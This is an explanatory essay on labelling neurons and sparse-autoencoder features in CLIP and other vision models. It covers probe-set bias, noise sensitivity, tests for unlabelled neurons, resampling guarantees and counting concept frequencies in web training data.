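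They compared the labels of 123 neurons and found that 60 had very different labels in the two sets. (Their appendix puts the number at 69.) Some neurons had nearly the same label both times, like neuron 9 below, but others did not:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (score) | Label from Pascal (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
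| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

The Pascal and ADE20k collections differ in what they show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons do not explain the result. If neuron 239 were polysemantic, it would respond to both pool tables and horses, and each probe set could have brought out one of the two. But when the researchers checked each of the 69 neurons' scores for both of its labels, only seven neurons passed the usual threshold of 0.04 for both.

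That conclusion seems too strong, because the score depends on how common a concept is in the images. Network Dissection counts a neuron as active on 0.5% of the total image area. If a concept covers less area than that, even a neuron that is active everywhere the concept appears can score no higher than the concept's area divided by its own. No neuron can therefore score 0.04 on a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the area. A perfect horse detector would fail the test on a collection with very few horses, so some of the other 62 neurons may also have two subjects.

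The full list of labels also suggests that some neurons detect things nobody had outlined in ADE20k. With ADE20k, seven neurons were labeled "pool table", but with Pascal the same seven were labeled airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV. A scene classifier is unlikely to need seven neurons for pool tables, and five of the seven scored below 0.07, so "pool table" was probably just the closest available label.

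The choice of probe set also affects the direction found for a concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find a direction for each of 32 concepts, once with each probe set. The directions predicted their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how well each probe set represented the classifier's training data. They reset the final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier and test images from its own dataset. They therefore recommend probe sets that resemble the training data, though they admit that few labelled ones exist. They tested Network Dissection on only one network, which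 was not a CLIP model. But CLIP's training images are far more varied than photographs of scenes, so the mismatch with collections like ADE20k is probably worse.

### Clear examples of the wrong subject

A poor probe set can also produce top images that suggest a clear but incomplete meaning. The same problem has been shown in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated BERT's neurons in four collections of text. Depending on the collection, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles, to historical events with dates, or to something else. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. A researcher who used only one collection could easily have concluded that a neuron had a single, simple meaning.

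Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrowness of common text collections. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, and the sentences of one collection fill only part of it. The sentences that activate a neuron most are at one edge of that part, so they tend to be close together and share a subject. Another collection fills a different part of the space, so the sentences at its edge share a different subject. The same happens with combinations of neurons. The researchers also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning across collections, so a consistent pattern can be real.

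They did not test images, but the same argument applies. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a neuron's top images could all show one breed merely because those photographs are the most extreme in the dataset along that neuron's direction. Researchers could miss this problem more easily than if the top images were a jumble, because consistent images give no sign that anything is wrong.

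### Noise in the probe images

Labels can change even when the probe set keeps the same pictures. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the images used to probe a scene classifier. With a standard deviation of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about five of 255 brightness levels, the noise changed MILAN's descriptions of about 28% of neurons in the deepest convolutional layer and Network Dissection's labels for about 6%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures were 42% and 18%, although the images still looked unchanged to people.

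MILAN produces free-form descriptions, so Srivastava and colleagues had to decide when a new wording counted as a new meaning. They compared 500 pairs of descriptions by hand and chose a cut-off that balanced false positives and false negatives. Earlier layers were much more stable under Network Dissection, with noise of 0.05 changing fewer than 1% of the labels in one middle layer.

Deliberate changes to the probe images had a much larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues adjusted the pixels of selected images to lower a neuron's activation on its current concept and raise it on another. They changed the Network Dissection labels of more than 80% of neurons in the higher layers by altering fewer than 10% of the probe images, with no pixel value changing by more than 4/255. They changed one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 images, or 4% of Broden.

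Random noise in the probe images is more relevant to ordinary work than deliberate tampering, which few researchers have to worry about. The noise slightly changes the neuron's activations and also changes its label, but it should not alter what the neuron responds to. The label probably changes because several candidates often fit almost equally well, which is likely when the probe set contains few good examples of the neuron's real subject.

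### What OpenAI's team could see

Goh and colleagues avoided the worst of these problems because they had millions of held-out images to search, and a person or meme was about as common in those images as in CLIP's training set. If 1 image in 100,000 reaches a neuron's highest interval, finding 50 of them takes about five million images. A set of 50,000 would contain an average of 0.5 images from that interval, so it might include no examples from the upper end of the neuron's range.

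Missing kinds of image are unlikely to explain why the team could not interpret three of the 50 neurons, though those neurons may respond to very rare concepts. When an outsider uses ImageNet to study a CLIP neuron and finds the results unclear, missing images are one of the first explanations to consider.

Outsiders can get closer to CLIP's training set by using other images from the web. The million LAION-400M images that Hoang and colleagues used should include celebrities, logos and printed text. But OpenAI limited the number of image-text pairs for each of its queries, so concepts will appear at different frequencies in CLIP's training set. A million images would also contain only about ten examples of a concept found in 1 of 100,000, so at most about ten of the 100 top images Hoang and colleagues collected for each neuron would show it.

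### Sparse autoencoders trained on ImageNet

Sparse autoencoders help with polysemantic neurons but not with missing images. If a concept is absent from the images used to train an autoencoder, nothing in the training pushes it to learn a feature for that concept.

With the simplest version of the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on active features, the benefit of learning a feature is easy to calculate. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the activations whenever it appears, and no other feature accounts for it. Without a feature of its own, the concept adds $a^2$ to the error for each image that shows it. With one, the best setting for the feature is $a-\lambda/2$ (if $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$), and the loss for that image falls by $(a-\lambda/2)^2$. Averaged over all the images, the benefit of learning the feature is

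$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is now the concept's frequency in the autoencoder's own training images. A concept in 1 of 100,000 images is worth a hundredth as much as an equally strong one in 1 of 1,000, which is roughly the frequency of a single ImageNet class. When the number of features is limited, the rare concept is likely to lose out, and if $p$ is zero there is no benefit at all. The missing part of the activation then stays in the reconstruction error or gets spread over related features, such as ones for suits and flags.

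A feature missing from an autoencoder is harder to fix than a poor probe set. A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds to Trump can test this by running pictures of him through the finished model. But if an autoencoder never learned a feature for Trump, running better pictures through it will not add one, so the researcher has to train it again.

ImageNet is still a common choice for this work. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) trained autoencoders for three of CLIP's Vision Transformers on ImageNet's training set, and *VisualScratchpad* (2026) did the same for six layers of a large CLIP model. *Beyond Semantics* used only four randomly chosen patches per image. If an object covers 10 of an image's 256 patches, there is only a 15% chance that four random patches include any part of it. However, patches in late layers also carry information from elsewhere in the image.

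The mismatch is clearest in *From What to How* (2025), which examined CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B and other large web collections. Its autoencoders for the general-purpose models each learned 30,000 features from ImageNet alone. For a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions, it used collections of skin-lesion images.

Some evidence suggests that features learned from ImageNet work on other kinds of picture. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on such features using ImageNet photographs and tested them on new photographs, pencil sketches and artistic versions. It reports that the features carried over. But the test pictures had the same class labels as the training pictures, so a sketch of a terrier tests whether a terrier feature works in a new style, not whether the autoencoder has a feature for something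 ImageNet leaves out. The study also used DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. A closer parallel comes from language models. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, autoencoders trained on general web text failed to isolate a chat model's direction for refusing requests, and training a new one on chat data solved the problem.

Some groups have trained autoencoders on a CLIP model's own training data, which is possible when that data is public. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained its autoencoders on CC12M, the web images and captions its CLIP models had learned from, plus a collection of pictures in several styles. It also tried CLIP models trained mainly on captioned ImageNet pictures, and the autoencoders for those models produced features that were hard to interpret. Because the CLIP models themselves differed, the comparison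 doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder's training images.

*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* used a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B and 4.5 million images from the same collection. If a concept appears in 1 of 100,000 images, a random sample of that size would contain about 45 examples of it, while the full collection of about two billion images would contain about 20,000.

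## What to do when a neuron has no clear examples

When a neuron's top-activating images have nothing obvious in common, the probe set may lack the images that would activate it most strongly, but there are other possible causes. The table lists the main explanations and the result that would support each. More than one can apply to the same neuron.

| Explanation | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
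| The probe set lacks the concept | Activations jump when the researcher switches to images like the training data, or shows printed words |
| The concept is present but rare | Activations jump when the researcher adds more images from the same source |
| The neuron is polysemantic | The top images form a few groups, each with a clear subject, and new pictures of each subject activate the neuron |
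| The neuron never activates | It stays at zero on every image, including images optimised to raise it |
| The neuron has meaning only together with others | No subject activates it reliably, but a combination of neurons picks one out |
| The candidate labels have no word for it | People can predict which new images will activate it, but no label scores well |

### More images, then different images

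The cheapest test is to run ten times as many images from the same source through the model and see whether the highest activation keeps rising. Some rise is normal. Goh and colleagues note that high activations tend to thin out exponentially, so the share of images above an activation $a$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-a/s}$ for some constant $s$. Ten times as many images should then raise the maximum by about

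$$s\ln 10 \approx 2.3s$$

The gap between the activation that 1 in 100 images exceeds and the activation that 1 in 1,000 exceeds is the same size, so a researcher can measure it on the original probe set.

Suppose 1 in 100 images activates a neuron above 3, and 1 in 1,000 above 5. If this trend continues, the maximum should be a little over 8 in 50,000 images and a little over 10 in 500,000. If the maximum in the larger set is 25 instead, that set probably contains something the smaller one lacked. If several of the new top images share a subject, the neuron's concept was just rare in the smaller set. Comparing the top ten images is safer than comparing single maximums, which are noisy.

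If no image strongly activates the neuron, a concept that would do so is unlikely to be common in the source of those images. With 500,000 images, the researcher can rule out, at 95% confidence, any such concept that appears in more than about 1 in 170,000 images.

Automatic labels can change as the probe set grows. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on up to 50,000 ImageNet images, one neuron's label ended up as "signage", after smaller sets had produced "merchandising" and "slogan". *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) found that labels improved more slowly beyond about 15,000 images. But it labelled sparse-autoencoder features learned from ImageNet, which are likely to be fairly common in ImageNet, so a CLIP neuron for a minor celebrity could need far more images.

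The next step is to switch to web images, or to the model's own training images if they are public, while keeping the number of images the same. If the neuron's activations jump more than those of other neurons in the layer, the old source lacked the right kind of image. The comparison is needed because web images contain more logos and lettering than ImageNet, which may raise many neurons' activations at once.

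### Neurons that never activate

Sometimes a neuron has no clear examples because its output is zero on every image tested. In CLIP's ResNets, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron can look inactive even though its value before ReLU varies from image to image. The images with the highest values before ReLU may hint at the neuron's subject. Optimising an image to activate the neuron also has to use the value before ReLU, because small changes to the pixels have no effect on the output while it is zero.

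The problem is better documented for sparse autoencoders, where researchers call inactive features "dead." In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) count a unit as dead if it stays at zero for all inputs during training or evaluation. The count therefore depends on the inputs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures inactivity over 10,000 training steps, or at least ten million tokens (pieces of text or image), and notes that using a single batch often mislabels rare features as dead.

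A feature can look dead because it was tested on too few image patches. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) trained an autoencoder on ImageNet activations from SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, and found 600 features that were active on fewer than one in ten million patches. Only 231 of these never activated. Most of the other 369 would also have looked dead in a test on one million patches.

A feature can also be dead because the autoencoder trained badly. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same autoencoder design to many models and found that the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Every language model it tested had some setting that left no features dead, but for many vision models most features stayed dead even with the best setting. High rates were associated with extreme values in particular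 dimensions of the model's activations. A dead feature is therefore weak evidence about what the original model represents.

### Printed words and the "Imbewu" image

A multimodal neuron responds to its subject's name, so printed words can make up for missing photographs. The researcher can print full names such as "Halle Berry" as well as single words, and should check whether the words that activate the neuron share a subject or only some letters. Goh and colleagues, for example, found one neuron that responded to both "actor" and "velociraptor". If no word activates the neuron, it may still have a clear subject, such as an art style or something written in a script that CLIP can't read.

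Testing a neuron with words works only if someone thinks to try the right ones. Optimised images can reveal words that nobody thought to try. One made for the South Africa neuron spelled out "Imbewu", the title of a television drama the researchers had not known about. A list of common English words would probably not include it, and ImageNet has no class for it.

But the neuron responds to more than this drama, and someone who had only this image could easily have chosen too narrow a label. To find the right one, they could test the neuron on pictures from "Imbewu", other pictures connected with South Africa, and pictures from other countries' television dramas. If "Imbewu" and the other South African pictures activate the neuron but the foreign dramas don't, its subject is South Africa. If "Imbewu" and the foreign dramas activate it but the other South African pictures don't, its subject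 is television drama.

Optimised images can also show whether a neuron is really polysemantic. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responded to cars and to cats' heads. The optimised images contained a whole cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. The researchers concluded that the neuron detected both, rather than something the two share, even though car lights look a little like cats' eyes.

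An unreadable optimised image proves little, because the technique can fail on neurons with a clear subject.

### Generated test images

Several recent methods search for a neuron's subject by generating images of candidate concepts. *LINE* starts with ten ImageNet class names, including the five whose photographs activate the neuron most. A language model proposes a new concept based on the names and their scores. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the method also tries a broader concept that summarises the highest-scoring ones.

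The search for one neuron's label began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the neurons had a winning label that was not among the ImageNet names. But the search can fail if the starting names are too far from the subject, as happened with a feature for graduation attire.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts without images or labels. It calculates how changing the words in an image generator's prompt would affect the neuron, then adjusts the prompt to raise the neuron's activation. The method can only use words in the vocabularies of two language models, so it would probably never produce "Imbewu".

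Other methods generate images to check a label rather than to find one. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort a neuron's top 20 images into groups, label each group, and generate pictures from each label. A label's score is the percentage of its pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" scored 98% and "small round beards" scored 26%. Only 1% of probe images pass this threshold, so the second label still seems related to what the neuron responds to.

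The method's labels scored 86% on average, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead comes from discarding labels that do badly on the same test. Without that step, the method's average was 73%. The average was also lower, at 75%, for a network trained on satellite images, which the image generator produced poorly.

Before labelling neurons, Ji and colleagues drop those whose 99th-percentile activation is less than ten times the median, because they consider these to have no clear preference. This filter is a bad idea for CLIP neurons that may respond to rare subjects. A concept that appears in 1 of 100,000 images has almost no effect on the 99th percentile, so the filter could discard a neuron that responds only to one person.

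Ferrando and colleagues label features without test images. They feed a blank white image to the vision encoder of a model that can answer questions, add one feature's direction to the encoder's activations, and prompt the model to describe the image. The descriptions were worse than labels based on the feature's top images, but they sometimes corrected a mistake. One feature's top images had produced the label "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image produced a description of the branches. Combining the top images with the added direction worked best. The method only works for encoders connected to a language model.

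### Controls

A label can score high on generated images and still describe the neuron poorly. *LINE*'s labels separated generated pictures of a concept from control images almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.95. But their average correlation with the neurons' activations on real images, estimated with SigLIP, was only about 0.05, and the three older methods did no better.

A low score doesn't rule a label out either. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, compared photographs with generated versions of the same scenes. When a photograph contained the object a neuron was labelled with, the generated version activated the neuron less in 66% to 74% of cases. The figure was above 90% for photographs chosen because they strongly activated the neuron, but that comparison is unfair because almost any other picture would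 activate it less.

It is therefore better to collect real photographs of the suspected concept where possible, and to compare them with photographs of other things. Following earlier work, Sen Sarma and colleagues accepted a label if at least 80% of the photographs of the concept activated the neuron and these activations were significantly higher than those for other photographs. Of 64 neurons in a scene classifier, 25 met the first condition and 24 met both. The one that failed the second condition was a "skyscraper" neuron, which was active on 80% of skyscraper photographs but also on 70% of the others.

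The significance test is easy to pass. One neuron whose label included "fence" passed even though 62% of the other photographs also activated it. Random photographs are therefore weak controls. For a politician, the controls should be other politicians in similar settings, as in the speech photographs that Goh and colleagues used for the Trump neuron.

Editing an image allows even closer control, because everything but the suspected object can stay the same. *LINE* used a generator to remove a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, and the matching neurons' activations fell to nearly zero. Sometimes the generator failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture, making the result impossible to interpret. MAIA, a language-model agent described in *Beyond Top Activations*, can generate and edit images on its own. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance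 with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a step in which the agent tests its conclusion on images with and without the suspected feature, and revises it if the results contradict it.

### The rest of the activation range

A label that passes these checks may still apply only to the strongest activations, as with the East Africa neuron, so the researcher should also look at images with mid-range activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives each range of activations its own description, such as "cat or dog". If the mid-range images show the same subject less clearly, the label probably holds. If they show an unrelated subject, that suggests the neuron is polysemantic.

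The lowest activations can be useful too. Goh and colleagues found that exercise, sports and music events produced the most negative activations in a neuron they associated with mental illness. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses both extremes to test neurons in monkeys' visual systems. It generates images from 15 descriptions of what should excite each neuron and 15 of what should suppress it, then checks whether the responses fall at opposite ends of the neuron's range.

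If the examples make no sense anywhere in the neuron's activation range, the neuron may have meaning only in combination with others. CLIP, for example, represents jealousy mainly with a neuron for success and one for grumpiness. To test for this, the researcher can train a linear classifier to recognise a suspected concept from the whole layer's activations. If the classifier does much better on new images than any single neuron, the concept lies along a direction that combines several neurons.

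A sparse autoencoder can suggest directions to examine even when you have no concept in mind. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the top images for the original units looked polysemantic, while those for autoencoder features showed single attributes, such as blond hair or a water background. If a neuron's top images are no more alike than those of random directions, there is little reason to keep trying to label it.

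Finally, the pattern may exist but the labelling method has no word for it. *Describe-and-Dissect*, which writes a caption for each top image and summarises the captions, did worse when its captions had to come from a fixed list. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) drops candidate concepts that seem to be absent from the probe images. This prevents some false labels, but if the neuron's real subject is one of the missing concepts, the method has to label it as something else. Researchers may also be unable to name a pattern. Goh and colleagues suspected interesting differences between their three Africa neurons but felt they lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise them.

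### Resampling and the 2025 guarantees

Once a neuron has a label, the researcher can check how much that label depends on particular images. Yan and colleagues draw 100 new probe sets of the same size from the original one, picking images at random and allowing repeats. They label the neuron again with each set and list the most frequent labels until the list covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. The images need to go through the models only once, so in their test this added about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time.

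Each image is missing from about 37% of the resampled sets, so a label that depends on a single image will often change. If the same two unrelated labels recur, the neuron may be polysemantic. If the labels vary widely, there are probably too few good examples. Alternating between near-synonyms is harmless. For a ResNet-50, a neuron's most common label appeared in an average of 67% of runs with CLIP-Dissect and 79% with Network Dissection. A stable label can still be wrong, because the resampled sets can't include any image that was missing from the original.

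Yan and colleagues also proved two guarantees. The faithfulness guarantee concerns how well a chosen label $\hat{c}$ fits the neuron $f$, compared with the best label on the list, $c^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{sim}(f,\hat{c}) \ge \text{sim}(f,c^*) - 2r$$

where sim is the true score over all images of the kind sampled, and $r$ is the largest likely error in a score measured on the probe set. For intersection over union,

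$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidate labels and $n$ is the number of images that activate the neuron, fit the label, or both. With 20,000 candidate words and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing a label within 0.1 of the best takes about 2,700 such images. If these are 1 in 1,000 of all images, the probe set needs 2.7 million.

The proof assumes a finite list of labels and independently sampled probe images. It shows only that the chosen label is close to the best one on the list, and even that label may describe the neuron poorly.

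The stability guarantee gives a minimum probability that the list from the 100 runs contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other label's by some margin. The guarantee is stronger when the margin and the probe set are larger. With 20,000 words and 1,000 relevant images, a single run on fresh images is guaranteed to find the right label 95% of the time only if the margin is at least about 0.16 in intersection over union. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse one probe set, so the stated probability is probably too high.

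These assumptions fail for many of the neurons that are hardest to label. The probe set may lack the concept, the list may have no word that fits, or a polysemantic neuron may have two labels that fit equally well. The guarantees are most useful after the earlier tests have ruled out these problems.

### Leaving a neuron unlabelled

A researcher should leave a neuron unlabelled if no candidate label clearly beats its controls, or if the label keeps changing between unrelated subjects. This will happen often. When Ferrando and colleagues set minimum scores for their labels, roughly a third of the 7,690 active features were left without one. A polysemantic neuron can have several labels, as long as each passes the controls separately.

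It helps to record the number and source of the probe images, the words tried and the highest activation reached for each unlabelled neuron. Finding no pattern in 50,000 ImageNet photographs says little about a neuron that might respond to a person or a meme. If the neuron still shows no pattern after five million web images, 20,000 printed words and several optimised images, its concept is much less likely to be missing from the probes or rare in them, and the researcher has better reason to look at combinations of neurons instead.

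## Counting a concept in the training captions and images

Suppose a researcher has labeled a neuron with a concept, such as a particular politician. To judge whether the training data explains the neuron, the researcher needs to know the concept frequency, which is the number of training pairs that contain the concept. The researcher can count the captions that mention the concept, the images that show it, or the pairs that do both, and these three counts can differ a great deal.

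### From captions to matched pairs

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) developed a way to get all three counts for very large collections. They started with 4,029 concepts from 27 datasets used to test image models. Some were class names, such as "tench" and "churro", and others were nouns from the datasets' captions and prompts.

To search the captions, a program picks out the nouns and reduces each to its base form, so that "cranes" becomes "crane". It then builds an index that lists the captions containing each word. The count for a one-word concept is the number of captions listed under that word. For a concept of several words, the program looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that appear on every list, whatever order the words come in.

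Images have no words to index, so Udandarao and colleagues ran a tagging model called RAM++ over every picture. They gave it the 4,029 concepts with short descriptions written by GPT-4. The description of the tench, for example, mentioned a greenish or brownish freshwater fish. For each concept, RAM++ estimates the probability that the picture shows it. The researchers accepted only probabilities above 0.7 because lower thresholds let in more wrong tags, but this leaves some pictures of a concept uncounted. They also considered tagging the images with CLIP, but it did poorly on fine-grained classes, and using it would have been circular.

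The last step keeps the pairs that appear on both the caption list and the image list for a concept. For LAION-400M, tagging the images took 2,070 hours on one machine and indexing the captions took 7,200.

### Eight pairs with cranes

In the invented training set below, the concept to count is the crane, meaning the bird.

| Image shows | Caption | Caption count | Image count | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
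| crane (bird) | Cranes over a lake | yes | yes | yes |
| crane (bird) | Crane wading at dawn | yes | yes | yes |
| crane (bird) | Grus grus, Sweden | no | yes | no |
| crane (bird) | Our holiday in Sweden | no | yes | no |
| building crane | Crane at the docks | yes | no | no |
| building crane | Tower crane for hire | yes | no | no |
| insect | Crane fly on a window | yes | no | no |
| angler, building crane | Fly fishing with a crane behind | yes | no | no |

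The caption count is six, the image count is four, and two pairs are included in both counts. A person going through the set would find three pairs in which the picture shows a crane and the caption names it.

The ambiguous word "crane" inflates the caption count, because four of the six captions are about machines or an insect. Checking the image tags removes all four. A synonym has the opposite effect, because the index doesn't connect "Grus grus", the scientific name of the common crane, with "crane". That pair is therefore missing from both the caption count and the matched count. The descriptions given to RAM++ account for synonyms when it tags images, but the caption search doesn't.

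A search for a name of several words can return irrelevant captions or miss relevant ones. A search for "crane fly" finds two captions, including the one about fishing. If the index ignores capital letters, a search for "Halle Berry" would also find a caption about berries on sale in the German city of Halle, and it would miss one that reads "Halle at the Oscars". The tagger can tell an insect from an angler, but a written description is much less useful for distinguishing actors' faces. When Udandarao and colleagues counted people in a separate test, they searched the captions for the exact full name and didn't check the images.

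The table also gives the share of a concept's pictures whose captions mention it. Schrodi and colleagues argued that this share affects CLIP more than raw word counts do. The automatic method gives two out of four, or 50%, while the true figure is 75%.

### Rare concepts and misaligned pairs

When Udandarao and colleagues applied the method to five collections, they found that concept frequencies have a long tail, with a few very common concepts and most of them rare. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies for the size of the dataset. They picked 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake, for a new test set called "Let It Wag!". The median count for these concepts was about 98, or roughly 1 in 4 million pairs in LAION-400M. A probe set of five million random images from that collection would contain only about one example of such a concept.

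They also counted misaligned pairs, in which the image and the caption share none of the 4,029 concepts. To check the results, they judged whether the caption was relevant to the image in 200 random pairs from each of four collections.

| Collection | Misaligned, automatic count | Misaligned, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not checked |
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
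| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |

The two columns agree fairly well, given that 7.0% of 200 is only 14 pairs. But the program and the people may have flagged different pairs, even though their totals are similar. For example, the program would flag a picture captioned "Grus grus, Sweden" if the picture and caption shared no other concept, even though the caption names the bird.

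In other cases the definition is very lenient, because one shared concept is enough. A photograph of a politician with the caption "man on a stage" counts as aligned, since both contain a man. The 5.3% therefore doesn't measure how often captions leave out a person's name.

YFCC-15M consists of photographs from Flickr, where users often write about the occasion instead of the picture. LAION-400M probably does better because its makers discarded every image-caption pair with a CLIP cosine similarity below 0.3, as Qu and Xie (2025) explain in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. This filtering may not be the whole explanation, since LAION-Aesthetics comes from a larger collection that its makers also filtered with CLIP.

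Concept frequencies were similar across the collections, with correlations between pairs of datasets ranging from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M). This suggests that a concept common in one web collection will usually be common in another. The correlations are much weaker evidence that this holds for named people. CC-3M's makers removed proper names from its captions, yet its frequencies had a correlation of 0.96 with those of YFCC-15M, so the ordinary objects on the list must account for most of the agreement.

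### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues wanted the counts in order to test whether CLIP models recognise common concepts better than rare ones. They asked each model to choose the right class name for pictures from 17 datasets, then compared its accuracy on each concept with the number of matched pairs in its own training set. The relationship was roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

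where $f$ is the number of matched pairs and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in $f$ goes with the same gain of $b$ percentage points. The average accuracies for three of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model and training set | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
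| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Over the last three columns, the ViT-B/32 gains about 7 points for each tenfold increase in pairs. At that rate, a concept with 100 pairs would need 900 more to gain the first 7 points and another 9,000 to gain the next 7.

A count of zero doesn't show that a model never saw the concept. Both LAION-400M models did slightly better on the zero-count concepts in the first column than on those with 1 to 10 pairs. Some of the zero-count concepts were probably in the training set under another name or in pictures that RAM++ failed to tag, though a model can also guess well from related concepts.

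The pattern held when the researchers counted concepts in only the captions or only the images, and in models trained on entirely synthetic pairs. It also held when they took a training set of 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. For some models, accuracy dipped among the most frequent concepts. The researchers suspect the cause is ambiguous words such as "watch" and "bear", and broad ones such as "dog", which covers many different-looking animals.

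The researchers found a similar trend for people. Of 50,000 people in the Wikidata database, only about 10,000 appeared by name in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make headshots of 360 of these, and human raters accepted the likeness more often when the person's name was more frequent in the captions.

These results measure performance, and a model could recognise a person or a bird without having an individual neuron for it. They are also averages over groups of concepts, which hide how much individual concepts vary. Nobody changed the frequency of a concept to test the effect, so common concepts may be easier to recognise for reasons other than frequency.

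Later work has partly confirmed the link. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on matching pictures with captions, using only pictures whose objects never all appeared together in the model's training set. They summarised the frequencies $f_1,\dots,f_n$ of the $n$ objects in a picture by the geometric mean

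$$f_{\text{avg}} = (f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n)^{1/n}$$

so two objects with 100 and 10,000 pairs count the same as two with 1,000 each. This average predicted how often the models found the right match, even though the combinations were new to them. For the best models, the trend flattened as they approached a perfect score. The study isn't fully independent, because it uses the same counting method and shares three authors with the 2024 paper.

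Qu and Xie found that the frequency of single concepts leaves something out. They measured how strongly two words $c_1$ and $c_2$ go together in LAION-400M's captions with pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{pmi}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

which compares how often the words share a caption with how often they would by chance. If each word is in 1 of 1,000 captions, chance would put them together in 1 of a million. If they actually share 1 of 10,000, the ratio is 100. The researchers generated pictures of 200,000 pairs of things and asked a CLIP model to name one of the two. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs that went together most than for the 5% that went together least. In real photographs, pasting in a small picture of an unrelated object lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

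The two 2025 studies seem to disagree about whether combinations matter because they tested different things. CLIP can handle a new combination and still do better on a familiar one. The second finding is relevant to neurons because pictures of a politician often include flags, podiums and colleagues, and a model may rely on them.

These results don't set a limit on today's leading models. The CLIP models in the 2024 paper are now old, and the effect varied even among them. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on "Let It Wag!", a drop of 30 points. The strongest model tested, which was larger and trained on more carefully filtered data, dropped by less than 12 points, from 83.4% to 71.9%.

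### What people leave out of captions

Some things are common in pictures but rare in captions because people seldom mention them, which linguists call reporting bias. A photograph from a football match is more likely to have the caption "at the game today!" than one that says how many people are standing behind the field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. "A group of cats" is usually as informative as a caption needs to be, even if there are exactly six, and someone photographing a dog has no reason to mention that there are no parrots.

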